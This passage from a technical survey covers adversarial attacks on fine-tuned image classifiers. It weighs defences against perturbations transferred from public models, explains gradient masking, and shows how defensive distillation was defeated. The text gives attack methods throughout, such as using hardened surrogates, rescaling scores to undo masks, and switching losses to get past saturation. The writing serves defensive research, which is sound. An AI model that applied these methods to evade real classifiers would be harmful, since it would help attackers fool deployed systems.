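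Other ways of altering the input seem no better. Zhou and colleagues tested 19 kinds of alteration, including blur, noise and compression, on a traffic-sign classifier. Even at the highest severity, the AdvEncoder attack described earlier succeeded more than 40% of the time against all of them, and at that severity several also badly reduced accuracy on clean images.

Wang and colleagues' other defence retrains the private model until its internal representations differ from the public model's. The fine-tuner starts with a finished classifier whose first $K$ layers are copies of the public ones, unfreezes everything, and minimises the classification loss subject to

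$$\sum_{x \in X_{train}} \big\| \, |W_s| \circ (T_K(x) - S_K(x)) \, \big\|_2 > D_{th}$$

Here $T_K(x)$ and $S_K(x)$ are the public and private models' outputs at layer $K$. The vector $|W_s|$ contains the sum of the absolute weights on each neuron's outgoing connections, and $\circ$ is entrywise multiplication, so neurons with more influence on the next layer count more. The fine-tuner can raise the threshold $D_{th}$ as long as accuracy stays acceptable.

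On faces, this "neuron distance" training reduced targeted attack success to 30.87%, while accuracy fell only to 95.69%. On irises, targeted success fell to 12.6% and accuracy rose to 91.0%. Non-targeted attacks still succeeded 91.45% of the time on faces and 94.83% on irises. This difference makes sense because a targeted attack has to bring the private representation close to a particular point, while a non-targeted one only has to push it out of the right class. Training the face model took two hours instead of a few minutes.

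The retraining also hid which public model the classifier came from. Wang and colleagues had found a way to identify it with a few queries, using an image crafted to drive the last frozen layer of a candidate public model to zero. If the private model used that layer, its output depended only on the constant terms in its head, which were nearly equal for all labels. They measured how unevenly the output was spread across labels with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal and close to 1 when one value dominates. The coefficient was at most 0.058 for the correct public model and at least 0.443 for the others. After neuron-distance training, it was more than 0.98 for the correct model, so the test no longer identified it.

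The constraint is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, because it compares only neuron activations. Suppose the private model's features at layer $K$ are one tenth of the public model's, and its outgoing weights are ten times as large. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, the two models give identical outputs and every perturbation transfers. The constraint's left side nevertheless rises from zero to nine times the weighted size of the public features. The drop in targeted success shows that retraining did change the models' behaviour, but a fine-tuner cannot infer protection from the value of $D_{th}$. The gradient-orthogonality penalties in the previous section measure something that affects transfer more directly.

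Wang and colleagues saw no clear countermeasure for the attacker, who they assumed would lack the private training data and so could not repeat the retraining. That assumption is reasonable if the data are a factory's inspection photographs, but less so if they are pictures of celebrities or traffic signs.

### Pruned two-class models

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, set out to stop non-targeted attacks as well. They surround the ordinary private model with many small checks, which they call distilled differentiators. Each differentiator is a copy of the public model that the fine-tuner has pruned and trained to tell just two classes apart. The system then handles an input as follows:

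1. The ordinary private model classifies it, say as person 12.
2. The system picks five differentiators at random from those that compare person 12 with somebody else.
3. If all five answer "person 12", the system accepts the result. If any of them disagrees, it rejects the input as adversarial.

To make a differentiator, the fine-tuner runs images of its two classes through the public model and removes the connections and filters that respond least to them. The fine-tuner then alternates between retraining the unfrozen layers to recover accuracy and pruning them further. Different pairs of classes activate different parts of the network, so the differentiators are unlike the public model and one another.

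The voting rule probably provides part of the protection. Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of person 40 so that the main model classifies it as person 12. Most of the differentiators the system might pick have never been trained on person 40. If the perturbation does not transfer to them, their answers are more or less arbitrary. If five such answers were independent coin flips, all five would be "person 12" only 3% of the time.

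Wu and colleagues compared this defence with both of Wang and colleagues' on 83 faces and 43 traffic signs:

| Defence | Accuracy, faces | Non-targeted success, faces | Accuracy, signs | Non-targeted success, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 99.8% | 96.5% | 95.2% |
| Deleted pixels | 49.0% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 40.9% |
| Neuron distances | 95.1% | 79.0% | 94.0% | 62.7% |
| Differentiators | 91.6% | 8.5% | 92.9% | 8.1% |

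The differentiators worked far better against non-targeted attacks, but they reduced accuracy by 6.5 points on faces and 3.6 on signs. Checking an input took 2.11 seconds on one processor core, compared with 0.54 seconds for the private model alone. Wu and colleagues put the extra memory at 3%, but that is roughly one bit per weight, enough to record the pruning of only one differentiator. The 83 faces make 3,403 pairs, and storing a record of that size for each pair would take about 48 gigabytes.

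Pruning without the two-class checks does little against the attacks. When Zhou and colleagues removed 60% of the weights from ordinary encoders, the attacks weakened only slightly, and accuracy dropped by nearly 30%.

The low success rates also depend on the attacker not knowing about the defence. Wu and colleagues measured success on faces for attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

| What the attacker knows | Targeted success | Non-targeted success |
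|---|---|---|
| No defence in place | 92.5% | 99.8% |
| Nothing about the defence | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| The method, but not the pruning ratios | 10.1% | 40.0% |
| Enough to rebuild the exact pruned models | 26.2% | 80.1% |

The last row describes a very strong attacker, with what amounts to white-box access to the pruned models. The row above it is closer to an attacker who has read the paper. Pruning ratios, the share of each layer that the fine-tuner removes, also leave an attacker little to guess. Wu and colleagues report that workable ratios fall within a narrow range and that more than half of the differentiators can share the same ones, so an attacker could try several. To rebuild the models, the attacker would also need images of the right classes, because those images determine which connections to prune.

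Wu and colleagues conclude that the system stays robust when the attacker knows the strategy. Their figures support this for targeted attacks but hardly for non-targeted ones. The 40.0% rate comes from attacks on a single differentiator, and the description suggests that the 80.1% rate does too, but the system uses five. If the five failed independently, a perturbation that fools each one 80.1% of the time would fool all five about 33% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because all five come from the same public model and their failures are probably correlated. Either rate would be several times the 8.5% for an attacker who knows nothing.

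### Secret reparameterisation

A fine-tuner can also secretly rewrite the public weights in a form that computes the same function, then fine-tune the rewritten model. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposed this for language models and reported that, across four model families, it reduced the success rate of attacks carried over from the public model from 67–89% to 18–31%.

Such rewriting can reorder a network's hidden units or rescale them. Reordering cannot protect the fine-tuned model. Take a block with one hidden layer,

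$$h(x) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $\sigma$ acts on each hidden unit separately. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which puts the hidden units in a new order, and replace $W_1$, $b_1$ and $W_2$ with $PW_1$, $Pb_1$ and $W_2P^\top$. Since $\sigma$ treats every unit alike, it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it, and

$$W_2P^\top \sigma(PW_1x + Pb_1) + b_2 = W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = h(x)$$

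The reordered model starts out identical in behaviour to the public one. To see what training does to it, list all the model's weights in one vector $\theta$. Reordering the units only moves entries around in this list, so it amounts to multiplying $\theta$ by a larger permutation matrix $Q$. The function does not change, so $L(Q\theta) = L(\theta)$ for every $\theta$ and every batch of training data. Differentiating both sides gives $Q^\top \nabla L(Q\theta) = \nabla L(\theta)$, and multiplying by $Q$ gives

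$$\nabla L(Q\theta) = Q\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ from the reordered weights is then

$$Q\theta - \eta \nabla L(Q\theta) = Q\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)\big)$$

This is the ordinary step followed by the reordering. The same is true of every later step, so the fine-tuned weights are a reordered copy of those the fine-tuner would have reached without it.

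Most fine-tuners use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and another, $v$, of its square, and moves each weight by $\eta\, m / (\sqrt{v} + c)$, where $c$ is a small constant. It also corrects both averages for starting at zero, using factors that are the same for every weight. All these operations work entry by entry, so reordering the gradient's entries reorders those of $m$, $v$ and the step in the same way, and the argument still holds.

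The only remaining differences are random. Dropout may switch off different units, LoRA may start from different random values, and the computer may round sums differently. Two runs from the same public weights would also differ in these ways. An attacker who submits images or text never reads the private model's hidden units, so their order does not matter. The reordered model computes the same function, so it has the same input gradients and errs on the same perturbed inputs.

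Rescaling is different. In a ReLU network, the fine-tuner can multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by some positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the output. Attention layers allow a similar trade between pairs of matrices. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of all these scaling factors, with $d_i$ the factor for weight $i$. Now $L(D\theta) = L(\theta)$ implies $\nabla L(D\theta) = D^{-1}\nabla L(\theta)$, and a step of gradient descent becomes

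$$D\theta - \eta D^{-1} \nabla L(\theta) = D\big(\theta - \eta D^{-2} \nabla L(\theta)\big)$$

Fine-tuning the rescaled model is therefore the same as fine-tuning the original with a separate learning rate of $\eta / d_i^2$ for each weight. If a unit's rescaling factor is 10, the learning rate is 100 times lower for its incoming weights and 100 times higher for its outgoing weights. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so with Adam the rate is $\eta / d_i$ (ignoring $c$) and these rates change by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

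So rescaling can lead to a different fine-tuned model with different input gradients, but only by making the learning rates uneven. Nothing in it steers training away from the public model's weaknesses, and before the first training step, the rescaled model is exactly as vulnerable as the public one. The large drop that Tan and colleagues measured would have to come from the rescaling or from some other difference between the training runs. Testing each rewrite on its own would help to show which.

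### Adversarial fine-tuning

The fine-tuner can instead remove the weaknesses through adversarial fine-tuning, which means training the private model on its new task with fresh adversarial perturbations at every step. But most public models are not robust to begin with, and some earlier researchers had concluded that robust fine-tuning was impossible without robust pretraining.

Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, tested six ordinary public models on five image tasks. When they trained with full-size perturbations from the start, many models barely learned their task. A Swin transformer, a common image model, ended with 7.7% accuracy on clean images of 100 types of aircraft. Ordinary fine-tuning starts to adapt a model within the first epoch, but with perturbations of 4 out of 255 brightness levels, accuracy on the aircraft did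 not reach 5% until after epoch 30 of 50. Longer delays went with worse final performance.

Their remedy is to introduce the perturbations gradually. If $\epsilon_g$ is the bound the fine-tuner wants to resist, the bound used in epoch $t$ is

$$\epsilon(t) = \epsilon_g \cdot \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{t - 12}{25}\right)\right)$$

The model first learns the task on clean images for about 12 epochs. The bound then grows steadily to its full size at epoch 37 and stays there until training ends. Jumping from zero to the full bound usually made accuracy collapse again. The table shows some results for a bound of 4 out of 255, with accuracy on clean images before the slash and accuracy under attack after it.

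| Public model and task | Fixed bound | Gradual bound |
|---|---|---|
| Swin, aircraft | 7.7% / 4.8% | 73.8% / 32.0% |
| ConvNeXt, aircraft | 7.6% / 4.5% | 78.4% / 38.0% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, cars | 2.8% / 1.6% | 90.9% / 74.1% |
| Swin, everyday objects | 80.0% / 57.2% | 85.4% / 56.4% |
| ViT, dog breeds | 56.4% / 20.0% | 70.7% / 15.7% |

With the gradual method, the models that had failed did learn the task, and clean accuracy was higher throughout. But at this bound, the fixed method gave higher accuracy under attack in 9 of the 30 combinations of model and task, mostly where it had learned the task. At a bound of 8/255, the gradual method gave higher accuracy under attack in 28 of the 30.

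These results come from a white-box attack, an automatically tuned version of PGD with full access to the private model. An attacker who has only the public model should do less damage within the same bound, though Ngnawé and colleagues did not measure transfer. They also did not test LoRA or other methods that freeze most of the public weights.

Training against a seven-step attack takes about eight gradient computations per update instead of one. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that fine-tuners can often replace the multi-step attack with a single FGSM step, which reduces the number to two. A model trained from scratch this way can suddenly lose its resistance to stronger attacks while still resisting FGSM. This happened much less often during fine-tuning, and it did not happen with linear probing even at a perturbation bound of 32.

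Stability under linear probing does not by itself protect the model, however, because the encoder remains public and as fragile as before. When Zhou and colleagues adversarially trained only the head of a traffic-sign classifier, attacks crafted on the public encoder still succeeded more than 50% of the time on average.

### Gen-AF

Zhou and colleagues designed Gen-AF specifically to defend against perturbations crafted on a public encoder. It has two stages. In the first, the fine-tuner trains the whole model on perturbed images, with a learning rate 50 times lower for the encoder than for the head. An extra loss term penalises changes that the perturbations make to how similar the images in a batch are to one another, so that the encoder keeps the structure it learned in pretraining.

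In the second stage, the fine-tuner measures how much the adversarial loss rises when each layer's weights change slightly. The fine-tuner then freezes all but the 20% of layers that matter least for robustness, and trains those normally on clean images to recover accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues compared Gen-AF with other forms of adversarial training on STL10, using an encoder pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLR. Gen-AF reached 68.69% accuracy on clean images and between 62% and 69% under five universal attacks. The best alternative, TRADES, which balances clean accuracy against robustness in its loss, reached 50.79% on clean images and about the same under attack. Plain PGD training reached 22.19%. In a separate timing test, an epoch took 21 seconds with Gen-AF and 61 seconds with TRADES.

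The separate learning rates may explain much of this advantage. In a test of the first stage on another SimCLR encoder, raising the encoder's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 reduced clean accuracy from 77.84% to 24.51%, close to what plain PGD training achieved in the comparison. Large adversarial updates early in training seem to destroy the pretrained features, which is consistent with Ngnawé and colleagues' results. The fine-tuner can avoid this by making smaller updates or introducing the perturbations later.

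Gen-AF's protection was uneven. For ten encoders pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy under AdvEncoder, averaged over six tasks, ranged from 63% to 77%. But among encoders pretrained on CIFAR10, one model's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 84.40% to 14.20% under Ban and Dong's universal perturbation. Compared with ordinary training, Gen-AF lowered one model's clean accuracy on STL10 by 23 points and raised another's on ImageNet photographs by 29. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so a gain that large suggests that the ordinary models had not been fine-tuned as thoroughly.

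The design of the tests is a bigger concern. As printed, the algorithm crafts its training perturbations only once, before adversarial training begins. A model can learn to resist a fixed set of perturbations without resisting new ones, and using a fixed set would also help explain the short training time. The main tests used perturbations crafted on ordinary public encoders, not on the defended models, so they measure only whether Gen-AF stops an attacker who uses the public model as downloaded. An adaptive attacker could run Gen-AF on other data and use the resulting model as the surrogate.

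### Hardened models as surrogates

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) shows how much such an attacker might gain. The researchers adversarially trained 36 image classifiers and found that adversarially trained models produce more transferable perturbations than ordinary ones. They measured transfer on a subset, using four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean more transfer.

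| Source of the perturbations | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained targets lost only 16 points to perturbations made on ordinary surrogates, but 51 to perturbations made on adversarially trained ones. Gen-AF's tests correspond to the first case, which is easier to defend against. A fine-tuner who hardens a private model and tests it against perturbations from the ordinary public model could therefore badly overestimate its protection.

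Awad and colleagues attribute the effect to the features each model uses. For a picture of an ostrich, maps of the pixels that most influenced an ordinary network's answer highlighted the texture of the feathers and patches of background, while maps for the adversarially trained version highlighted the head, body and legs. Most models that classify accurately rely on body parts like these, so a perturbation that disrupts them should work on many of those models. The maps cover only a few pictures, but the explanation agrees with the earlier account of non-robust features, since adversarial training discourages a model from using those features.

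The bounds in the experiment account for much of the effect's size. The models were trained against perturbations of up to 2/255, but the transferred perturbations had a bound of 16/255. Even at 5/255, a white-box PGD attack cut the accuracy of DenseNet201, one of the adversarially trained targets, from 64.89% to 9.71%. So these targets had little robustness left at 16/255, and ordinary surrogates failed to find perturbations that hardened surrogates could find. The experiment does not show whether hardened surrogates would have the same advantage at the bound used to train the targets.

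None of the targets were fine-tuned from the surrogates. The closest comparison is between ordinary models from the same family, and in several of these pairs the hardened surrogate's advantage was reversed. Perturbations from an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.45%, compared with 11.95% for those from the hardened DenseNet121. The corresponding figures were 14.35% and 22.90% for two sizes of EfficientNet, and 33.90% and 39.45% for two sizes of vision transformer. A fine-tuned copy is even closer to its public model, so an ordinary public model may already be about as good a surrogate as an attacker could want for ordinary models fine-tuned from it.

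A provider that hardens a public model can benefit the models fine-tuned from it. In the transfer experiments described earlier, an adversarially trained public model gave the best protection. It also gives fine-tuners a better starting point. When Ngnawé and colleagues repeated their aircraft test with an adversarially pretrained Swin, fixed-bound training gave 74.0% accuracy on clean images and 56.5% under attack. The ordinary Swin, trained with the gradual method, had matched this clean accuracy but reached only 32.0% under attack.

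Publishing a hardened model mainly endangers other people's models. It is a somewhat better surrogate for attacking unrelated ordinary models, by about 6 points of accuracy in Awad and colleagues' tests, and a much better one for attacking unrelated models that have had the same light adversarial training. Light hardening is the worst choice for a provider, because it improves the surrogate without protecting models fine-tuned from it against perturbations of the size attackers are likely to use. But withholding hardened weights would only delay a capable attacker, who can download an ordinary public model and adversarially train it.

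## How gradient masking works and where it can be placed

Gradient masking makes a model's input gradient zero, random or misleading, so gradient-based attacks such as FGSM and PGD fail to find the model's weaknesses, which remain in place. Defenders can build a mask on purpose, but one can also appear by accident during training. The fine-tuner can mask the private model, or the provider can mask the public one.

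### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) adopt an earlier definition, under which a defence masks gradients if it "does not have useful gradients" for crafting perturbations. They reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and found three kinds among the defences they examined. Masking can also be learned during training, for example when a model's gradients come to point in the wrong direction. It can be partial too, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes metrics for its strength instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

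Gradients are shattered when they do not exist or are wrong. One cause is thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value between 0 and 1 with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, entry $k$ is 1 if the pixel value is greater than $k/10$, so 0.57 becomes five ones followed by five zeros. Raising the value to 0.58 does not change the encoding, so the derivative there is zero. At 0.6 the encoding jumps and has no derivative. Yet a perturbation of 0.031, a common bound, raises the value from 0.57 to 0.601 and flips the sixth entry, which may change the network's output substantially. Numerical errors can also shatter gradients, as can smooth operations for which following the gradient increases the loss only over a short distance.

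Stochastic gradients depend on random choices that the model makes each time it runs. The pixel deletion that Wang, Yao and colleagues tested makes gradients stochastic. If the model deletes 40% of the pixels, a single gradient calculation gives zero for the deleted pixels and shows how to fool the model when exactly those pixels are missing, but the model deletes a different 40% on its next run.

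Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation. Suppose a defence cleans an image by moving it halfway towards the nearest of several stored clean images, and repeats this 50 times before classifying the result. Each round halves the effect of a small change to the input, so the derivative shrinks to $2^{-50}$, about $9 \times 10^{-16}$. But a perturbation that makes a different stored image the nearest one moves the result close to that image instead. If each round doubled small differences, the derivative would be about $10^{15}$ and would approximate the model only for changes far smaller than any useful perturbation.

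### Saturated outputs

A defender can also mask gradients just by multiplying a model's outputs by a constant. Take a model with two classes and raw scores $z_1$ for the correct class and $z_2$ for the wrong one. The margin is $m = z_1 - z_2$, the probability of the correct class is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$, and the usual cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$. Its input gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p)\, \nabla_x m, \qquad 1 - p = \frac{e^{-m}}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

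The direction comes from $\nabla_x m$, and $1 - p$ affects only the length.

Suppose an image has a margin of 5 and some perturbation within the bound lowers it by 6, to $-1$, so that the model errs. If the defender multiplies both scores by 20, the clean margin becomes 100 and the perturbed margin becomes $-20$. Every prediction stays the same, so the same perturbations fool the model. With exact arithmetic, the attack would also work as before, since PGD uses only the signs of the gradient.

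Computers, however, round the results of arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number can be as small as about $10^{-38}$, but adding anything below about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) calculate in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that $p$ therefore rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes 16.6. The effect on the gradient depends on how the model computes its probabilities.

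Some two-class models have a single output, which a sigmoid function turns into the probability $p$ of one class. For inputs of that class, the software computes the gradient from $p - 1$. When the margin exceeds 16.6, the computed gradient is exactly zero, so PGD never moves from its starting point.

A model with two softmax outputs has one gradient term for each class:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_1 - 1)\, \nabla_x z_1 + p_2\, \nabla_x z_2$$

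Past a margin of 16.6, the correct class's term becomes zero. The wrong class's term, $p_2$, keeps full precision up to a margin of about 88, because the number format is much finer near 0. Between those margins, the attacker gets a gradient for the wrong class's score only. That gradient has the right direction if the two scores always move in exactly opposite ways, and is partly wrong otherwise. Beyond 88, $p_2$ is too small to store at full precision. Some hardware sets such values to zero, and some stores them less precisely up to a margin of about 103.

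| Scores multiplied by | Margin | True value of $1-p$ | Gradient with one output | Gradient with two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $6.7 \times 10^{-3}$ | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | 20 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | Zero | Wrong class's term only |
| 10 | 50 | $1.9 \times 10^{-22}$ | Zero | Wrong class's term only |
| 20 | 100 | $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$ | Zero | Zero on some hardware |

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found this kind of mask in a published CIFAR-10 model. Almost every entry of the model's gradients was zero, and 100 steps of PGD found few adversarial perturbations. Dividing the model's scores by a constant changed none of its predictions but let PGD find many more. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues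 (2025) likewise identify underflow and rounding as major reasons why attacks using cross-entropy overestimate robustness.

The threshold at 16.6 comes from the software rather than the model. Barron and colleagues remove it by computing $e^{-m}/(1 + e^{-m})$ directly, which keeps the gradient accurate up to a margin of about 88. With standard code in the 16-bit format bf16, the threshold is only 5.5, so even the unscaled model in the example is close to it.

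Training can take a model past the threshold even if a defender does nothing. Barron and colleagues calculate that the margin on memorised examples stops growing at about 18.4 with a common setting of the Adam optimiser and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Their experiments on small networks trained on modular arithmetic agreed with this.

### Masking by accident

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) came across saturated models while studying machines that read paper ballots. They trained undefended classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble. The task is easy, and the models became extremely confident. Mahmood and colleagues then ran PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. For a small ResNet trained on clearly filled or empty bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step on all 1,000 images. For a three-layer convolutional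 network, it was zero on all the filled bubbles and none of the empty ones. A linear classifier had no zero gradients.

They traced the zero gradients to the last layer by comparing two similar-looking marks that the ResNet had classified. One had scores of 49.2 and $-48.6$, a margin of 97.8, and its gradient was zero. The other had a margin of 36.6 and a nonzero gradient, as expected from the arithmetic for two outputs.

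To measure how much of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking, Mahmood and colleagues repeated a stronger version of PGD with a non-saturating loss based on the difference between the raw scores. They also trained a second ResNet on a harder dataset that included borderline marks. Under the cross-entropy attack, this ResNet kept 16.8% accuracy at a bound of 4/255 and 64.7% at 16/255, although a looser bound should only help the attacker. With the other loss, its accuracy was 0% at both bounds.

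The ResNet trained on clear bubbles had some real robustness as well as a mask. With perturbations of up to 16/255, it kept 100% accuracy under one loss and 99.5% under the other. At 64/255, the figures were 100% and 50%. When the attacker could change every pixel to any value, accuracy was 100% and 0%.

Saturation does not explain every accidental mask. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small image-denoising network, the front end, before a finished classifier. They froze the classifier and adversarially trained the front end for at most one epoch, with a very low learning rate of around $10^{-6}$. Every part of the system was differentiable, and the front end had a skip connection, a direct path that normally helps gradients to flow. The combined models nevertheless resisted PGD almost completely:

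| Classifier and images | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | Bypassing the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR10 | 97% | 96% | 85% | 1% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70% | 68% | 28% | 2% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82% | 79% | 48% | 21% | 0% |

AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks by Croce and Hein, includes Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs. An attacker can bypass the front end by computing gradients on the frozen classifier alone, because the front end barely changes an image.

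Boytsov and colleagues checked the gradients of a larger ResNet for numerical faults. None were infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% were small, as was also true without the front end. The most extreme gradients were 10 to 100 times more extreme than in ordinary models. This rules out saturation and suggests the form of shattering in which a smooth function's gradient misleads the attacker. They do not explain how so little training produces the effect.

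Adversarial training can produce gradient masking instead of robustness. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that when a model is trained against one-step FGSM perturbations, its loss can start to curve sharply near the training images. FGSM takes one long step in a straight line, so it misses the nearby points where the loss is high. Since the training only penalises errors on FGSM perturbations, the model can lower its training loss by making FGSM fail.

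*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) studies masking in models trained with differential privacy, a method that limits what a model can reveal about any one training example. Boytsov and colleagues point out that the apparent robustness gain in that paper was limited to handwritten digits and low accuracy, so their own masks were far stronger.

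### Masking the private model

Hiding the private model's gradients does not protect it against a transfer attack, which never uses them. For example, multiplying the model's outputs by 20 does not change the label it gives to any perturbed input, so every perturbation that would have worked still works. Some masks, such as random pixel deletion, can lower the attack's success rate, but only because they also change what the model computes.

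Sitawarin and colleagues assume that operators already keep the weights secret, return only labels and watch for suspicious queries. They designed their defence for the transfer attacks that these measures don't stop. Gradient masking might slow an attacker who has stolen the private weights or who estimates gradients from the model's confidence scores, but neither attack relies on transfer.

One of Boytsov and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing this placement. The frozen classifier stands in for the public model, and the front end for the fine-tuner's mask. They adversarially trained the classifier with a bound of 2/255 before attaching the front end. The combined model kept 92.4% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks at a bound of 8/255, but perturbations crafted on the classifier alone reduced its accuracy to 15.2%. This attacker had an advantage over most real ones,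 because the frozen classifier was already trained for the target's task and included its head.

The mask would also mislead the fine-tuner, who would have measured 92.4% in their own white-box test. Fine-tuners can also mask gradients unintentionally. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024) finds that conventional adversarial defences shatter the gradients when applied to prompt tuning, which freezes a model and trains a few extra inputs to it.

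### Masking the public model

Masking the public model at least corrupts the gradients that the attacker uses. The provider hopes this will push the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's towards zero, which would reduce transfer. The mask would need no knowledge of future tasks and could protect every model fine-tuned from the public weights. It might also reduce accuracy less than adversarial training does.

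There is some evidence that a poor choice of surrogate can weaken an attack this much. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine transfer attacks on 181 ordinary and defended image classifiers. Against ordinary targets, attacks made with ordinary surrogates lowered accuracy by 49 points more on CIFAR-10, and 25 points more on ImageNet, than attacks made with the best defended surrogates. Against defended targets, attacks made with defended surrogates were slightly more effective.

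In Awad and colleagues' tests, the hardened surrogates did slightly better even against ordinary targets, probably because the surrogates' training was lighter and the perturbations were much larger.

Neither result is good evidence for masking. Fenaux and colleagues took their defended models from a public robustness benchmark, and none of the targets were fine-tuned from them. An adversarially trained surrogate may do badly because its weaknesses differ from an ordinary model's. But a masked public model still has the weaknesses that models fine-tuned from it inherit, and the attacker only needs another way to find them.

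The attacker also holds the public model's weights and can easily undo some masks, for example by dividing the scores by 20 or removing a front end. Many attacks on encoders don't use the scores. Zhou and colleagues push the encoder's representation of an image away from its original value, and *Downstream Transfer Attack* lowers the cosine similarity between the two. Multiplying the whole representation by 20 would not stop these attacks either, because the cosine would stay the same and the gradient of the distance would keep its signs. The provider would have to put the mask inside the encoder to obstruct them.

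No published study seems to have masked a public model, fine-tuned it and measured whether the mask survived. The likely answer depends on where the mask is and how the fine-tuner adapts the model:

- A mask in the provider's head disappears when the fine-tuner replaces the head.
- A fixed operation on the input, such as thermometer encoding, stays for as long as the fine-tuner keeps it, since training does not change it.
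- A mask that the encoder has learned survives intact if the fine-tuner freezes the encoder. Under full fine-tuning, it could fade.

The closest evidence on learned masks comes from adversarial training with FGSM. *ZeroGrad* (2021) describes earlier work that switched to PGD training to recover a model whenever it began to resist FGSM but not stronger attacks. This suggests that further training can undo a learned mask, but that training used strong perturbations, while most fine-tuners train only on clean data. There is weaker evidence from the front-end experiments, where very small weight changes created the masks, so similarly small changes might destroy them.

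The provider has a problem whether or not the mask survives fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning removes it, an attacker can remove it the same way and use the resulting model as a surrogate, as Arakelyan and colleagues did with unmasked encoders. If the mask survives, the private models still have the weaknesses it hides, and the attacker can search the public copy for them for as long as necessary.

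A lasting mask could also harm fine-tuners who rely on adversarial fine-tuning. If the private model's gradients are misleading, the perturbations used in training will be weak, and the resulting model may resist little beyond those weak perturbations.

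## Why gradient masking fails as a defence

An attacker needs a perturbation that works, and the model's gradient is only one of several ways to find it. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the perturbations that fool a model form the set

$$A(x) = \{\delta \in S : \arg\max_k z_k(x + \delta) \neq y\}$$

where $S$ is the set of perturbations within the bound and $z_k$ is the model's score for class $k$. The definition contains no gradient. Multiplying the scores by 20, as in the earlier example, leaves the decision boundary where it was, so $A(x)$ stays the same. If a mask also changes some of the model's answers, any protection from those changes is all that remains once an attacker gets around it.

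### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation looked at first like a nearly complete defence. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR10. The method divides a classifier's scores by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

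1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Use it at the same temperature to label the training images with a probability for every class.
3. Train a second network of the same size on those labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Deploy the second network at a temperature of 1.

The last step masks the gradients. The second network has learned scores large enough to give confident answers after division by 100, and the deployed version no longer divides them. In a later reconstruction, the absolute values of a network's scores summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. With scores that large, 32-bit arithmetic rounds most gradients to zero. The 2015 paper also reported that distillation could reduce a network's sensitivity to its inputs by a factor of $10^{30}$. Saturation alone could explain this, since the gradient shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$ and increasing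 the margin $m$ by 69 gives that factor.

Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified a standard attack by reducing the scores before the softmax and making two other small changes. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, they reported that the modified attack produced their chosen wrong label on 96.4% of digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. In the same month, two of the method's inventors, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that defensive distillation still stopped FGSM. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM failed even when the attacker divided the scores by $T$, and they could not explain why.

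The stronger attack in that paper replaced the loss. To get the label $t$, the attacker minimises the size of the perturbation together with

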